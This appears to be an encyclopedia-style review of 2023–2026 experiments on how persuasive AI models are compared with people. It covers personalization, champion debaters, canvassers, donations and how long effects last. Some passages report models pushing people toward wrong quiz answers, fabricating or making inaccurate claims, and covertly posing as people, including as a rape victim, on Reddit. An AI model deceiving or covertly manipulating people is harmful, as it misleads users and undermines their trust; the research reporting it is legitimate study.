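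Salvi and colleagues offered two explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point when they aren't losing to another person. Or people who met strong arguments may have concluded that an AI had written them. When the researchers adjusted for what people believed about their opponent, personalized GPT-4's advantage fell slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%, and remained significant. They took this as a sign that the advantage came from GPT-4's arguments.

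The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks because participants guessed after the debate, which may itself have shaped their guesses. Adjusting for such guesses can make the estimate too high or too low. Randomly choosing which participants learn at the start who their opponent is would avoid this problem. The researchers proposed a study in which people know from the beginning. Recognizing the AI probably doesn't explain its whole advantage, but it could explain part of it.

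### One model, one sample and no follow-up

The researchers tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was almost two years old when the article appeared. Like Curto, they called for tests of other models. They also acknowledged that the debates were anonymous and timed, with fixed stages, and described the work as a proof of concept, not a realistic measure of persuasion online.

About 45% of the participants were under 35 and fewer than 5% were 65 or older. Salvi and colleagues listed the unrepresentative sample as a limitation, as did Losada. Random assignment makes the comparison between opponents fair within this group, but the difference could be much larger or smaller in an older or less online population.

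"On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4" does not list the lack of a follow-up among its four main limitations. This omission matters most for the paper's warnings about propaganda, because a campaign that wants votes needs changed opinions to last until people vote. Participants gave their final rating in the exit survey after the debate, and nobody asked them again later. Some may have kept their new opinion, and others may have dropped it by the next day.

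## Larger experiments on AI persuasion, 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested the debate study's two main claims, that personal facts make an AI model more persuasive and that such a model can be more persuasive than people. Most used larger samples than West's group, and some had much stronger human opponents.

### Personalization in debates and conversations

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) was the smallest of these experiments and the closest to West's format. In it, 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, through an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants defended their own opinions instead of an assigned side. In one version, the model received each person's age, gender, profession, education and main country of residence, plus their scores on a short personality test. With this information, it moved 34% of people toward its side, compared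 with 43% when it had no personal information. Each figure has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Timm and colleagues' most successful version moved 51% of participants. It combined personal facts with invented statistics and had three AI agents plan each reply, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. They also noticed that much of the text in the personalized replies was sympathy and restatements of people's opinions, which left less room for facts.

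The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and several universities ran a far larger test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported it in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

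The researchers tried three methods of personalization. The first put the person's starting opinion and written reasons into the model's prompt. The second trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and party. The third used the same information to choose the most promising of several replies. The table compares the methods' average gain with that of other ways of making a model more persuasive.

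| Change to the model | Added persuasion, in points | Persuasion effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |

A reward model is a second model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be, so that the system can send the most persuasive one. It is a form of post-training, which means adjusting a model further after its main training. Developers' ordinary post-training also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

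Personalization therefore worked, but no method added more than a point. A rough conversion of West's result to the same scale puts personalized GPT-4 about 4 to 6 points ahead of plain GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues give an interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points for their average, which rules out a gain that large from their methods. West's interval is wide enough to include half a point, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. In both, the model without a personal profile could still read what people wrote and respond to it, so a profile may have little to add.

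### Why the results still conflict

Persuasion can be tested with donations as well as stated opinions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of reader.

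In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts that fitted the reader raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, posts that fitted the reader raised 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts raised 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than human-written ones in both experiments.

For the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues kept the AI's posts but replaced the human writers. The original writers were students and graduates trained in behavioral science, who wrote for all kinds of readers, while the new ones were ordinary people writing for someone like themselves. Better human targeting could explain the new gain. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. But this explanation remains a guess, because the researchers found no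 significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring raised donations.

Tailoring can also make an AI less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read experts' advice on a flood-protection budget for an invented city, then talked with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that argued against the advice. In a neutral tone, the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 0–100 scale, when it openly explained its points through their jobs or hobbies than when it did not. In a warm tone, tailoring did not weaken the effect. The arguments were the same in every version, so the study tested framing. By contrast, West's group told GPT-4 to hide the personal information it had and left it free to choose different arguments.

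Personalization can also look more effective than it is when an experiment has no untailored group for comparison. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues studied chatbots in election campaigns and first identified personalization as the most effective strategy in three experiments where all the chatbots tailored their answers. When Lin and colleagues added a group without tailoring, they found no significant difference.

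Researchers thus use one word for choosing an argument, changing how it is presented and telling people that it was made for them, and there is little reason to expect the three to work equally well. If the usual gain is as small as the one reported in *Science*, experiments with a few hundred people will also usually fail to detect it.

### Paid persuaders and the first meta-analysis

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), with Francesco Salvi as one of its lead authors, compared AI with human persuaders who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The bonus gave them a reason to try, which made the study a stronger test of the claim that AI can beat humans. The main experiment had 1,242 participants, most of whom answered a ten-question quiz for money. Either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them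 and pushed them toward an answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. The gap was larger when that answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it was right (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for a wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did.

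Claude's lead shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust it. After Claude tried to mislead someone who stayed confident in the right answer, it persuaded that person less often, but human persuaders showed no such decline. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the model's overall advantage was not significant. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to human or AI persuaders.

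In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including West's study and the quiz experiment. AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

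The average combines 12 very different comparisons, of which five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven used single messages. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and subject together, AI did better in conversations, though they warned that 12 results are too few for such a detailed analysis. Their search ended in May 2025. The tie therefore summarizes the early research and is weak evidence about how newer models perform in conversation.

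Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*. They showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and election rigging, written by either GPT-4 or the consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages were between 2 and 3 points more persuasive on average, with the advantage concentrated in right-leaning positions. Having GPT-4 write like a member of the reader's own party did not make its messages significantly more persuasive overall.

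### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Salvi and colleagues had called for tests of AI against competitive debaters and campaigners. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, including Helen Margetts, reported such tests in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Those people did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy issues, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

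The human side included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI side consisted of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers instructed to persuade through information, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

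In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points further than a neutral conversation did. The table shows how much less the others moved people.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
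| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The researchers coached debaters with a tool that let them practice against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The debaters' deficit then fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but these figures come from separate experiments with 56 and 43 debaters, so coaching may not account for all of the improvement. The coached debaters matched the AI only after the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' own message length and pace.

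The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The AI still beat them by 5.9 points (interval 4.3 to 7.5). This result answers much of the objection that West's human baseline was too weak, at least for newer models in written conversation.

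In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. That ratio is much less certain than the gap of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1), because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

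The setting still favored the AI in some ways. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, which ruled out prepared answers. They were also strangers communicating only in writing, so they could not use their voice, as a canvasser can, or rely on their reputation, as a friend can.

A language model had a much smaller advantage in formal debates. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), the model debated human experts, and five raters judged each debate without knowing who was who. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and convincingness. Its advantage may have been smaller because winning on judges' scores is a different task from changing the mind of the person one is talking to.

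### Persuasion by quantity

The researchers attribute AI's advantage in the 2026 experiments to how much information it can deliver in a short time. An unrestricted model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

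The *Science* experiments point the same way. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the prompt that asked for facts was more persuasive than prompts that asked for storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other prompts, but only 62% were accurate when it was asked for information. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. But false claims do not seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

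The test with the slowed-down AI is better evidence for this account than the correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restriction changed both speed and length, and a shorter message also has less room for explanation or for answering the other person's points.

Liu and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that AI sounds more certain. Claude wrote almost five times as many words as the human persuaders in the quiz, but its use of words such as "completely" and "totally" predicted its advantage better than its word count did. In the 2026 experiments, AI used such words less than humans did and was still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help on a quiz question with a right answer, but it can't explain AI's advantage in general.

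West's experiment fits the quantity account in one respect. The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences, it wrote less than its human opponents, and the timed stages removed most of the advantage of answering quickly. Without personal data, GPT-4 did not significantly beat the humans, a result similar to the later tie between coached debaters and a restricted AI. Neither team tested this explanation, which is inferred from comparing the experiments, and West's estimate for that version of GPT-4 is too imprecise to establish a tie.

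The account does not explain why GPT-4 did better when it had personal facts, since the length limit was the same. If that gain was not due to chance, GPT-4 may have made up for having few arguments by choosing better ones.

### Influence outside the experiments

Few people still dispute that AI can be persuasive in experiments, and the debate is now about whether this matters outside them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. Experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part in the conversation. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is modest given that the AI conversations themselves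 cost almost nothing.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts the experimental results but places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the world than to "quite contrived" tests, and considers the donation result overstated because people were giving away fractions of a pound. That last criticism is fair, and Hackenburg and colleagues also call the stakes low. Linch's broader judgment is based on an impression that is hard to check, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

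One of Linch's own examples suggests that experiments can understate what AI can do. OpenAI paid raters to compare GPT-4o's arguments with those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum without telling its users, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile. They also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim, which an ordinary experiment would not allow. But the forum's users have already agreed to listen, so the example does not answer Simon's point about attention.

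### How long the effects last

West's group did not measure whether the persuasion lasted, but later researchers did. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that Lin and colleagues' election chatbots raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

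The 2026 experiments had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policy issues again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Because some effect lasted for months, it is less likely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

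About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. The earlier effect on donations was no longer detectable, whether people had talked with Claude or with a canvasser.
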